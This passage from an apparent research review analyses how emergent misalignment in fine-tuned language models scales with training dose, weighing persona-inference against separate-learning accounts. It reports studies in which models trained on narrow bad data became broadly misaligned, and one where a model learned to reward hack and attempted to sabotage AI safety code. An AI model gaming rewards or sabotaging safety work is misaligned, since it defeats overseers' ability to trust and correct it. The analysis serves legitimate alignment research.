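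The narrow character's initial disadvantage may depend on the setting in which the model learns the behavior. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a default persona influences behavior in every context, while local personas are specific to particular contexts. They taught two small models four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the narrower the behavior learned under it tended to stay, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

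Zhao and colleagues also moved one prompt closer to the default by training the model to respond under it as it would with no special prompt. When they then taught the model sycophancy under that prompt, its rate there differed from its rate elsewhere by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the extra step. For goblins, the difference shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. This supports the idea that the starting state affects how far a behavior spreads. It doesn't establish that the model infers a speaker, because the overlap between prompts in the accumulation account would have the same effect.

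An exact tie between characters is also fragile. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained to give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally, which required penalizing changes to their behavior in other domains. The related conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), finds the general solution more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. One reader of the LessWrong version of the post suggested that a narrowly bad model occasionally fails to recognize a medical question and incurs a large training penalty for answering it properly, whereas a model that is bad everywhere can't make this mistake.

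If that is right, each medical example slightly favors "bad everywhere". An advantage of only 0.001 nats per example adds up to 6 nats over 6,000 examples, enough to turn odds of 1 to 4 into 100 to 1. Broad misbehavior would climb from 20% to 50% after about 1,400 examples and to 99% by the end. A plateau across that range of doses would therefore mean that the two characters assign almost exactly the same probability to the data.

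### When the choice of topic is evidence

A different consideration favors the narrow character. Suppose a colleague complains about 20 restaurants, all of them Italian. If the colleague chose the restaurants, you would suspect that they dislike Italian food, since someone who disliked restaurants in general would probably have complained about other kinds too. But if you chose them, you can't tell from the complaints whether the colleague dislikes Italian food or restaurants in general.

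The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths used this reasoning in their 2001 account of how people generalize. Under what they call strong sampling, each example is a random draw from all the cases a hypothesis covers. If it covers h equally likely cases, each example has probability 1/h, and n examples have probability 1/hⁿ. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, the smaller one therefore gains an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is called the size principle. Under weak sampling, the cases are selected independently of the hypothesis, so the examples only rule out inconsistent hypotheses and size has no effect.

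If "bad everywhere" covers ten equally likely topics and "bad only in medicine" covers one, each medical example is ten times more likely under the narrow hypothesis. Four examples would cancel odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of the broad one. More narrow data would then make the model's misbehavior narrower, so broad misbehavior would fade as the dose increased or never appear.

The principle probably fails in fine-tuning because the user's question sets the topic, and training usually adjusts the model to predict only the answer. Existing results also suggest that the topic is very weak evidence. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 bad answers about a single topic. If the model was inferring a character, it must have ignored the choice of topic almost completely. Even a 1% chance that the speaker chose each topic would make a medical example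 9% likelier under the narrow hypothesis. That is 0.086 nats per example, or more than 500 nats in favor of the narrow hypothesis over 6,000 examples.

People don't apply the size principle reliably either. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed it more often when told that the examples came from strong sampling, but still not consistently.

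### When no character fits

In the cases so far, at least one candidate could have produced the data. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none could have, the posterior still concentrates, under fairly general conditions, on the candidates closest to the process that generated the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which a candidate's log-probability for the data falls short of the true process's, and lower divergence means closer.

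*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the same relationship to find the system prompt that best explains a data set. With a given prompt, a model's average loss on the data equals the entropy of the data, which no prompt can change, plus the divergence between the data and the model's output. The prompt with the lowest loss is therefore the one whose output is closest to the data. If we treat characters as prompts, the closest character is the one that makes the training answers most probable, even if it is still a poor match.

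In the earlier example, the learner can represent only a good assistant, who gives a bad answer once in a thousand, and a bad one, who does so half the time. If 12% of the training answers are bad, neither fits the data well, but the bad assistant fits better by 0.14 nats per example. At 8%, the good assistant fits better by the same amount. With enough data, the learner becomes certain of whichever fits better, so the predicted rate of bad answers jumps from 0.1% to 50% as the bad fraction passes 10%. A learner that could represent a speaker with a 12% error rate would never make this jump. A sharp threshold may therefore show that the learner lacks intermediate characters.

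Fine-tuning should tend to smooth out such a step, because a model that gives 50% bad answers when the data contain 12% has an unnecessarily high loss, which further training would reduce. There is also some evidence from small models. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry et al., 2025) found that transformers, the type of network used in language models, were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single source. The transformers also generalized by combining familiar parts in cases where the Bayesian posterior was undefined.

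Training may also alter the candidate characters, which a posterior over a fixed list of characters doesn't account for. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning shifts the assistant toward darker characters and also degrades the model's ability to represent different characters. They had models fill in questionnaires while playing various personas, and the results suggest that harmful training made the personas less nuanced.

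### Can the curve be predicted in advance?

Persona inference can produce a step, a line, a plateau or a slow climb, depending on which characters we allow. A critic can reasonably object that an account this flexible predicts nothing, since some set of characters would match any measured curve.

The field's history partly supports the objection. Soligo, Turner and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which reported the experiment with archaic bird names, acknowledges that explaining such results afterwards is different from predicting them. According to a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website that connects donors with projects, AI safety researchers still lack a formal definition of a persona and a specific predictive theory. The proposal's author aims to provide both and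 reported in July that the basic predictions were mostly accurate in a toy setting.

Defenders can reply that a researcher could measure the characters and the evidence per example before fine-tuning. The researcher would write a system prompt for each character, use the original model to compute the probability of every training answer under each prompt, and add up the differences in log-probability. The method of Hu and colleagues could find the characters, which would leave the researcher less freedom to choose convenient ones. They generated number sequences with a model instructed to love a particular animal, and in 18 of 20 attempts their search recovered a prompt naming the animal from the numbers alone.

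The share of the evidence that training absorbs would remain unknown. If this share is the same for all data sets trained in the same way, it cancels out in comparisons, and a data set with twice as much evidence per example should reach its threshold at half the dose.

Researchers have made predictions of this kind for artificial data, where they know the possible sources. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) computes the exact Bayesian prediction at every data length and compares it with a transformer's loss and with the effects of interventions. It also cautions that good average loss alone does not show that a model is Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses a calculation with two known strategies, memorizing and generalizing, which tracked the one the transformer resembled across many training conditions.

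The closest work on real language models is *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, which Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Lecture 20*, a set of notes from an MIT course. Researchers start with pairs of answers, one marked as better, and measure how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to love owls, increases a model's preference for the better answer. They keep the pairs with the largest increases, remove any directly about the target behavior, and train a model on the rest without the prompt. The trained models adopted specific preferences, replied in a language absent from the data, or took on a different persona.

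This is good evidence that small differences in probability, measured beforehand, add up to a change in behavior. But the method selects data and does not predict how behavior changes with the dose. The accompanying theory is also closer to shared-direction learning, since it describes each example as a small push along a direction in a common space. Summing these pushes means summing the same log-probability differences that Bayes' rule would use, so a correct forecast based on them would support both accounts.

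Other attempts predict different parts of the result:

- Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measure how strongly a data set activates the internal direction for a trait, and use this to predict how much of the trait a model will show after training.
- Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.
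- *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives a forecaster 1,000 training examples, the training recipe and the model's starting rate of misaligned choices. The forecaster then estimates the probability that this rate will rise significantly, and by more than harmless training would raise it.

None of these predicts a whole dose-response curve, and neither do the straight lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found, which start from the rate on the training topic after fine-tuning.

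Measurements on the original model may also not be enough. Hu and colleagues recovered the hidden trait from some data sets that failed to transmit it through ordinary fine-tuning, so these data sets contained evidence that training did not absorb. Transmission increased when they added meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input. The share of evidence that a model absorbs may therefore vary between traits and training methods, in which case it would not always cancel out.

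Comparing data formats tests persona inference more directly. Li and colleagues presented the same content either as advice or as code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. If persona inference explains the difference, the code versions should raise the probability that the original model assigns to a bad character by less than the advice versions do. If both versions raise it equally, the difference must have another explanation.

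Predicting plateau heights would be an even more demanding test, because they don't depend on how much evidence the model absorbs from training. One could estimate the prior odds by having a pre-trained model continue many stories about a doctor who gives dangerous advice, and counting how often the doctor also behaves badly outside medicine. The estimate should match the height of the plateau after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

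Results from Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this match could hold at best for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. In one 14-billion-parameter model, changing the strength of a common penalty on large weights, or the number of trainable parameters in each layer, barely altered how unsafe behavior spread. Restricting training to the last three layers had a larger effect. Among models that had learned to give bad advice on the training topic at the same rate, those trained only in late layers gave less of it on other topics than those trained only in early layers. Both groups started from the same model and trained on the same examples, so their prior odds were the same and cannot explain the difference.

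## The curves that separate learning predicts, and why a sudden rise fits both accounts

Misbehavior can follow the S-shaped curve of the two-character calculation even if training strengthens behaviors one at a time, with no character involved. In the simplest models, the strengths of the behaviors rise smoothly from the first example. But a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities before it produces an answer, and this conversion alone can produce the S-shape.

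### Learning one behavior at a time

Start with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose each behavior has its own weight, and the training data pull that weight toward a limit. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is the squared distance from the limit, each example closes a small fixed fraction, k, of the remaining gap. After n examples, the behavior's strength as a share of its limit is

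s(n) = 1 − e^(−kn).

The fraction k depends on the learning rate and on how closely the behavior's usual situations resemble the training data. In a model trained on bad medical answers, k might be 0.01 for medical advice and 0.001 for financial advice. The medical behavior then reaches half its limit after 69 examples and 90% after 230, while the financial behavior takes 693 and 2,303. Both curves are steepest at the first example, so neither has a delay. Reaching 90% of the limit takes about 22 times as many examples as reaching 10%. That ratio was only 1.6 for two characters with prior odds of 1 to 10,000.

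In a linear model, behaviors that are learned separately differ in timing. If behaviors share weights and every example pushes those weights in the same direction, they all approach their limits on the same schedule. They differ only in how high those limits are, which depends on how similar each behavior is to the training data.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the same reasoning can apply if the similarity between examples, meaning how much a training step on one changes the output on another, stays fairly constant. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in an example with handwritten digits, this similarity is relatively stable throughout training, while the strength and direction of the push from each training example gradually change.

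### The same curve without a character

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one bad and one good, and let z be the bad answer's score minus the good answer's. The probability of the bad answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose z starts at −9.21, so that the model gives the bad answer about once in 10,000 times, and each training example raises z by 0.05. A constant rise is a good approximation to the early part of the exponential approach when the limit is far away. After n examples,

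P(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−9.21 + 0.05n))).

This is the same curve as the posterior for a bad character with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and 0.05 nats of evidence per example. The threshold is again 184 examples, but in this model one behavior becomes slightly stronger with each example, without any characters or inference.

The match doesn't depend on the numbers, because Bayes' rule and the conversion of scores into probabilities use the same arithmetic. Both add contributions on a logarithmic scale, exponentiate the sum and normalize the result, so each quantity in one account has a counterpart in the other.

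| Persona inference | Separate learning |
|---|---|
| Prior log-odds of the bad character | Bad answer's score before training, relative to the good answer's |
| Evidence per bad example | Rise in that score per bad example |
| Neutral example | Example that leaves the score unchanged |
| Contradicting example | Example that lowers the score |
| Evidence that carries over only partly to another topic | Weaker similarity between that topic and the training data |

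Both accounts also predict that the threshold depends on the logarithm of the starting probability, that there is a critical fraction of bad data, and that a model trained far past its threshold needs more good examples to recover. None of these results favors persona inference unless a researcher can measure the evidence for a character independently of the curve.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a more general version of the separate-learning account. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it produces an aligned answer. A small training step changes this score in proportion to the product of two factors. The first is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer will be aligned given the text so far. The second is how strongly the training example pushes on the tokens that distinguish aligned from misaligned answers.

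The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and almost vanishes near 0% and 100%, which produces the slow start, steep middle and plateau. A two-character posterior follows the same curve, because its slope is d × P(1 − P), where d is the evidence per example. Huang and colleagues also use Bayes' rule and the word "posterior" in their derivation, but their posterior describes which tokens appear in aligned answers and involves no speaker. Their theory assumes that similarities between examples stay relatively stable. Its main quantities are too large to compute for a language model, so their experiments test only whether training behaves broadly as the theory predicts.

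The constant push of 0.05 is a simplification. When a model trains on example answers, each push is proportional to its remaining prediction error, so the pushes weaken as the model assigns more probability to bad answers. For the behavior that the training examples demonstrate, this hardly affects the start of the curve but stretches the upper half. With the same starting score and initial push, the probability reaches 10% at 142 examples instead of 140, 50% at 204 instead of 184, and 90% at 408 instead of 228. A long upper tail doesn't by itself favor separate learning, since a posterior also has one if each new example provides less evidence than the last.

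Training changes behaviors outside the training topic less as the error on the training examples shrinks. Once the model has learned to give bad medical advice, further training changes its political answers little, and they may remain well below the threshold at which they turn bad. Broad misbehavior would then level off at a low rate, even without competition between a broadly bad character and a narrowly bad one.

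Gradient descent may fail to follow the posterior curve even if the characters are real. Suppose a model picks one of two characters at random for each answer, choosing the bad one with probability P, and training adjusts the log-odds of P. One training step then changes the log-odds by the learning rate multiplied by (P′ − P), where P′ is the posterior that Bayes' rule would give after the same example. If P is 0.01% and an example is 5% more likely under the bad character, Bayes' rule adds 0.049 nats to the log-odds. The training step adds only about 0.000005 times the learning rate, because its size is nearly proportional to P when P is small.

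In this model, the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/P. If the bad character were a hundred times rarer, reaching the threshold would take about a hundred times as many examples, rather than the 92 more that the Bayesian formula gives. Gradient descent approximates the Bayesian formula only if the character affects answers through scores that are added together, which is also how a shared internal direction would work.

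### Delays in the weights

Training can also produce a sudden rise without any conversion to probabilities. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices of weights in turn. The output is still a linear function of the input, but the weights no longer follow simple exponential curves during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the solution for networks with two layers of weights.

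The strength of each learned association, u, is the product of a weight a in one layer and a weight b in the next. The push on a is proportional to b, and the push on b is proportional to a, so when both are near zero, neither moves much. If a and b start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where s is the strength of the association in the data and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The solution is a logistic curve in training time. If u starts at 1/10,001 of its limit and 2s/τ is 0.05 per example, the curve passes its halfway point at 184 examples once again. This time it describes the strength of an association inside the network instead of the probability of an answer.

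The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a reasonable approximation in simulations with small random starting weights, including for a nonlinear network on the same task. They expect how well it fits nonlinear networks to depend on the problem. They also found that a network learns stronger associations sooner. A model could therefore acquire several behaviors in a series of jumps, starting with those most common in the data.

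Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, which are not all near zero, but many experiments on emergent misalignment use low-rank adapters. These keep the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. One matrix starts at zero and the other at random values. If those values are small, training starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though better solutions exist.

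Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, analyzed this situation for a problem in which one matrix has to match another. The adapter first turns toward the required correction, and then the error falls exponentially. The turning takes time proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the scale of the random starting values. Their experiments used only matrix problems and image classification, so the length of this delay in a language model is unknown.

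The result suggests training adapters with different values of α on the same examples. The prior probability of a bad character is a property of the original model, so it shouldn't depend on α. If smaller values of α delayed the onset, at least part of the threshold would come from the optimizer.

But adapters can't be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after one pass through the data. We can't tell from this final rate whether the rise was equally sudden without an adapter.

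Abrupt learning also occurs in other parts of language-model training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that a model can spend most of its training time near a saddle, and describes how the parts of a language model that track syntax appear abruptly, after which the model's error drops. A sudden change in syntax processing doesn't require a change of character.

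### What averaging hides

Suppose ten behaviors each start with a probability of 0.01% and follow the logistic curve. Behaviors closer to the training data rise faster, so the ten thresholds fall at 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 examples. Most experiments would report the average of the ten behaviors.

| Bad examples | Behavior with threshold 100 | Behavior with threshold 500 | Behavior with threshold 1,000 | Average of all ten |
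|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5% |
| 250 | 100% | 1% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 500 | 100% | 50% | 1% | 47% |
| 750 | 100% | 99% | 9% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 91% |

Each of the ten behaviors has a threshold, but their average rises in almost a straight line, from 10% at about 130 examples to 90% at about 980. The quickest behavior rises from 10% to 90% between 76 and 124 examples. Fitting the two-character formula to the average would give a prior of about 5% for the bad character, 500 times the rate at which the model misbehaved before training. This mismatch would correctly rule out a single two-character posterior behind all ten behaviors, but it would not show whether each behavior had its own threshold.

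Real misalignment is uneven in much the same way. The 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf tested never gave a misaligned answer to some questions, but gave one almost half the time to others. It gave at least one misaligned answer in 58 of 83 groups of questions. Measuring one model after training can't show whether a larger dose would have changed its answers to the remaining questions. Separate curves for each question, or for groups of similar questions, would help answer this.

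Averaging over training runs can also hide steps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small Qwen model, randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer of each, and trained them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data were multiple-choice questions, most copies scored near zero on a standard test because they hadn't learned the answer format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or better.

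A curve of the average score would show gradual improvement, even though each copy either learned the format or didn't. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on log-probability, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create them. If emergent misalignment behaves similarly, an average rate of 20% over five runs could come from one thoroughly misaligned model and four normal ones.

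*Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces concerns about group averages in animal experiments to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains how people who suddenly discover a rule at different times produce a smooth group curve. One remedy is to line up the individual curves at the point where each begins to rise before averaging them.

Averaging can flatten a set of steep curves, but it can't make a set of gradual ones steep. A sharp rise in an average over many questions and runs would therefore show that all the questions and runs changed at nearly the same dose. That would be evidence against separate learning with widely varying similarities, and for a common cause. A coarse judge could still exaggerate the sharpness. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct scores, so a small shift across the cut-off of 30 could reclassify many answers at once.

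### One direction for many behaviors

The common cause could be a shared internal direction instead of a posterior over characters. The main question is then why training on medical answers should move a general direction when it could change only the medical answers. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compared these two possibilities. Fine-tuning on different harmful data sets led to the same direction for general misalignment. The narrow behavior also had a direction, but models learned it only when training included a penalty for changing behavior outside the narrow domain.

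The general direction achieved a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and its loss was less sensitive to small disturbances. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. These results suggest that the model learns the general direction because it is more efficient. Pre-training has already given the model a direction that changes many outputs at once, so a small movement along it makes the harmful medical answers much more likely. Learning to give harmful answers only about medicine would take a more specialized change for less benefit.

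Let m be the model's position along the shared direction. Behavior i scores bᵢ + gᵢm, where bᵢ is its starting score and gᵢ is its sensitivity to the direction. It reaches a probability of 50% when m equals −bᵢ/gᵢ. Each behavior therefore has its own threshold, but the thresholds come in the same order whatever the topic of the training data. Under separate learning, the order should change with the topic, because legal behaviors are closer to bad legal advice and medical behaviors are closer to bad medical advice.

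Nadaf obtained a dose-response curve for a small group of such directions without any fine-tuning. Nadaf found them by comparing the original model's internal activity as it processed identical answers, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Adding the resulting pattern to the model at five increasing strengths produced misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. The curve rises slowly and then steepens, although the model received no training examples and so no new evidence about its character.

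Three models fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and sports advice had also shifted in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. When Nadaf blocked the directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Blocking the directions may therefore have kept it from learning to give bad advice at all, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the broad effect works through a separate general mechanism.

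Because these directions come from descriptions of a speaker, they might be how the model represents character. Persona inference and shared-direction learning would then differ only in what determines the size of each movement. Under gradient descent, even this difference is small, because a training example pushes m in proportion to how much a slight increase in m would raise the example's log-probability. If m represents the speaker's recklessness, this quantity measures the evidence the example provides for a slightly more reckless speaker. The accounts are easier to separate when changing the learning rate or the number of repetitions alters the movement but not the evidence.

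### Curves over training steps

Many published curves plot misalignment against training steps. A step is one update to the weights, usually based on a batch of several examples. Researchers can save several copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a single run, which takes much less compute than training a new model for each dose.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a 48-layer Qwen model with the smallest possible adapter, attached to one layer. The models gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on extreme-sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. Such an adapter writes along a single direction, so the researchers could track that direction during training. It rotated suddenly, and they linked the rotation to a rapid change in the model's behavior.

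*An Emergent Mirage* repeated the analysis on the financial data. At each step, the researchers compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five, so a rotation would appear as a spike. They found a spike near step 200, but it didn't line up with the rise in misalignment. None appeared in later phases of training, whether the data were good or bad. The comparison may not be fair because, as described, it sets the smallest adapter's rotation against a larger adapter's misalignment rates. Still, if the rotation caused the change in behavior, it should reappear whenever a model becomes misaligned in this setup.

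Arnold and Lörch (2025) looked for transitions in what the model writes. They used order parameters, which in physics are quantities that track a change of phase, such as the magnetization of iron as it cools. Their order parameters were plain-English questions that a language-model judge used to evaluate the model's answers at different points in fine-tuning. They also measured how much the overall distribution of answers had changed and estimated how much of that change each question captured. The transition in behavior came after the size of the gradient peaked.

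*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch attributed only about 3% of the total change to alignment, which deteriorated after changes in style and persona had peaked. This order fits persona inference, since a change of character should come before its effects. But a judge may notice a change in tone more easily than a rare harmful answer, so tone could appear to change first even if everything changed together.

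Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most extensive set of curves. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run made one pass through the data in 43 steps of 128 examples. At several checkpoints, the models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how they would respond to a betrayal, and a judge scored the completions for alignment. The researchers compared every model with a copy trained on secure code to remove the general effects of fine-tuning.

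Only two of the 12 models became misaligned under both random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. For five of them, the table shows the last checkpoint before it became statistically detectable and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model and seed | Last safe step | Examples seen by then | Coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
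| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 3,584 | 87% |

Broad misalignment thus appeared after most of the narrow behavior. Separate learning easily explains this order, because sentences about betrayal have little in common with code and so should have a later threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein regard TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, as closer to the deceptive coding task. TruthfulQA scores fell in 13 runs, compared with seven for general alignment, and followed progress on the coding task more closely. In two runs, however, truthfulness declined when the model had learned almost none of the task, which similarity alone doesn't explain.

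All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same sentences. This happened much earlier, after an average of 39% of the narrow task, as expected if overlap with the training topic determines the threshold. Persona inference can predict the same order if evidence about a character carries over only partly to distant topics.

The two Qwen3-235B runs are harder to explain as literal Bayesian updating. They used the same data, but one stayed safe for twice as many examples as the other. Random variation in which examples came first would have to be large to produce that gap. The gap could instead come from the optimizer, or from chance in detecting a small effect with 720 completions.

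Measuring misalignment differently can remove the delay. Nadaf tracked the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones at six points in a fine-tuning run on code. The first training step already predicted which questions would shift most, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.80. The slope of this relationship was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375. Much of the relationship reflected how easily each question shifts under any fine-tuning. Still, differences between questions had clearly formed early, even though almost all judged answers were still aligned at the end.

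Curves from reinforcement learning need separate treatment because the model generates its own training examples and is rewarded for those that score well. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could earn a reward. Its scores on the misalignment tests rose sharply at about the time it learned to cheat. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

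The timing links misalignment to cheating, but the sharp rise isn't evidence that the model inferred a character, because the number of cheating examples also rises sharply. A model that rarely cheats has few chances to be rewarded for it. Once rewards make cheating more common, each update includes more examples of it and has a larger effect. Misalignment could therefore rise suddenly even if it were proportional to the number of cheating examples.

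Wang and colleagues found results that fit this feedback. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers and saw misalignment increase during training. A version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard one. The corresponding versions of GPT-4o didn't differ in this way when fine-tuned on ready-made bad answers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial model's behavior matters more when it generates its own training data. Cheating doesn't always lead to broad misalignment, though. In another experiment, a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive but scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

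None of these curves can distinguish between the accounts, because training steps change other things besides the amount of evidence. During the first pass through the data, each step brings new examples, but it also changes the weights further and advances the learning-rate schedule. In later passes, the weights continue to change with no new examples. A checkpoint after 1,024 examples also differs from a finished run on those same examples, because the finished run would usually end with a learning rate near zero.

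Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at the default learning rate and again at 3% of that rate. The slower run kept 97.7% of the coding performance, but the alignment gap between insecure and secure training fell from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. If the model infers a persona, it could have absorbed enough evidence at the lower rate to learn the task but too little to cross the threshold for a bad character. If it learns behaviors separately, the slower run could have raised the scores of the coding behavior past their threshold while leaving those of more distant behaviors below it.

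Training loss appears to predict misalignment better than the number of steps does. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and data, misalignment increased roughly with the logarithm of the reduction in loss. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. The apparent advantage of some runs shrank as they judged more answers.

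A more informative experiment would train a separate model for each number of distinct examples, repeating examples as needed so that every run had the same number of updates and ended at a similar loss. If models trained on more distinct examples were still more misaligned, that would suggest that misalignment depends on the information in the examples as well as on how well the model has learned them. Even then, more varied examples could lead a model to show a behavior in more situations without inferring anything about the author, so the experiment would also need to vary what the examples imply about their author.

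## Evidence from examples placed in the prompt

Putting the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them avoids many of the complications of training. The weights stay fixed, so the learning rate, the warm-up and the number of passes can't affect the result. Every example is new, and the dose is the number of examples the model reads before the test question. Trying a hundred random selections of examples also takes far less compute than a hundred training runs. If models infer a character from examples, the posterior curve should be easiest to see in this setting.

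In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it works by inference. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well must infer what kind of document the text comes from. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained networks on artificial documents with this kind of coherence, and the networks learned from examples in prompts. The order of the examples also affected the results, which would not happen under exact inference from independent examples.

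### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues applied this idea to personas. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two express moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer. The researchers put up to 128 persona-matching answers in the prompt, then used the model's scores for "yes" and "no" to measure, without a judge, the probability of a matching answer to another question.

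They combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations as it runs. To make a steering vector, they averaged the model's activations over answers that matched the persona and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They then multiplied the vector by a strength, m, and added it to the activations at one layer. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

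Their formula adds the prior log-odds of the persona, b, to the evidence from N examples, γN^(1−α), which includes the correction for shrinking evidence described earlier. For steering, they assume that the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to the model's position along it. Adding the vector at strength m then adds am to the log-odds, where a is the effect of one unit of steering. Altogether,

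log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α),

and the logistic function turns this into the probability of a matching answer. (An intermediate equation in their paper has the opposite sign, which would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate.) In their interpretation, examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior.

With steering included, the threshold, or crossover point, becomes

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

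Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers it to 9, and subtracting 1 raises it to 25. If evidence instead grew in proportion to N, with γ = 0.25, the crossover without steering would still be 16, but the same steering would move it to 12 and 20. Unequal shifts therefore indicate that later examples count for less.

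Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of examples at 29 steering strengths, averaging each result over 100 random selections of examples. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict results at the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, their main model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It failed under very strong steering, where the answers approached an even split between "yes" and "no" even after many examples.

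### Does the formula describe a change of character?

These results are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale, but weaker evidence that the model updates a belief about a character.

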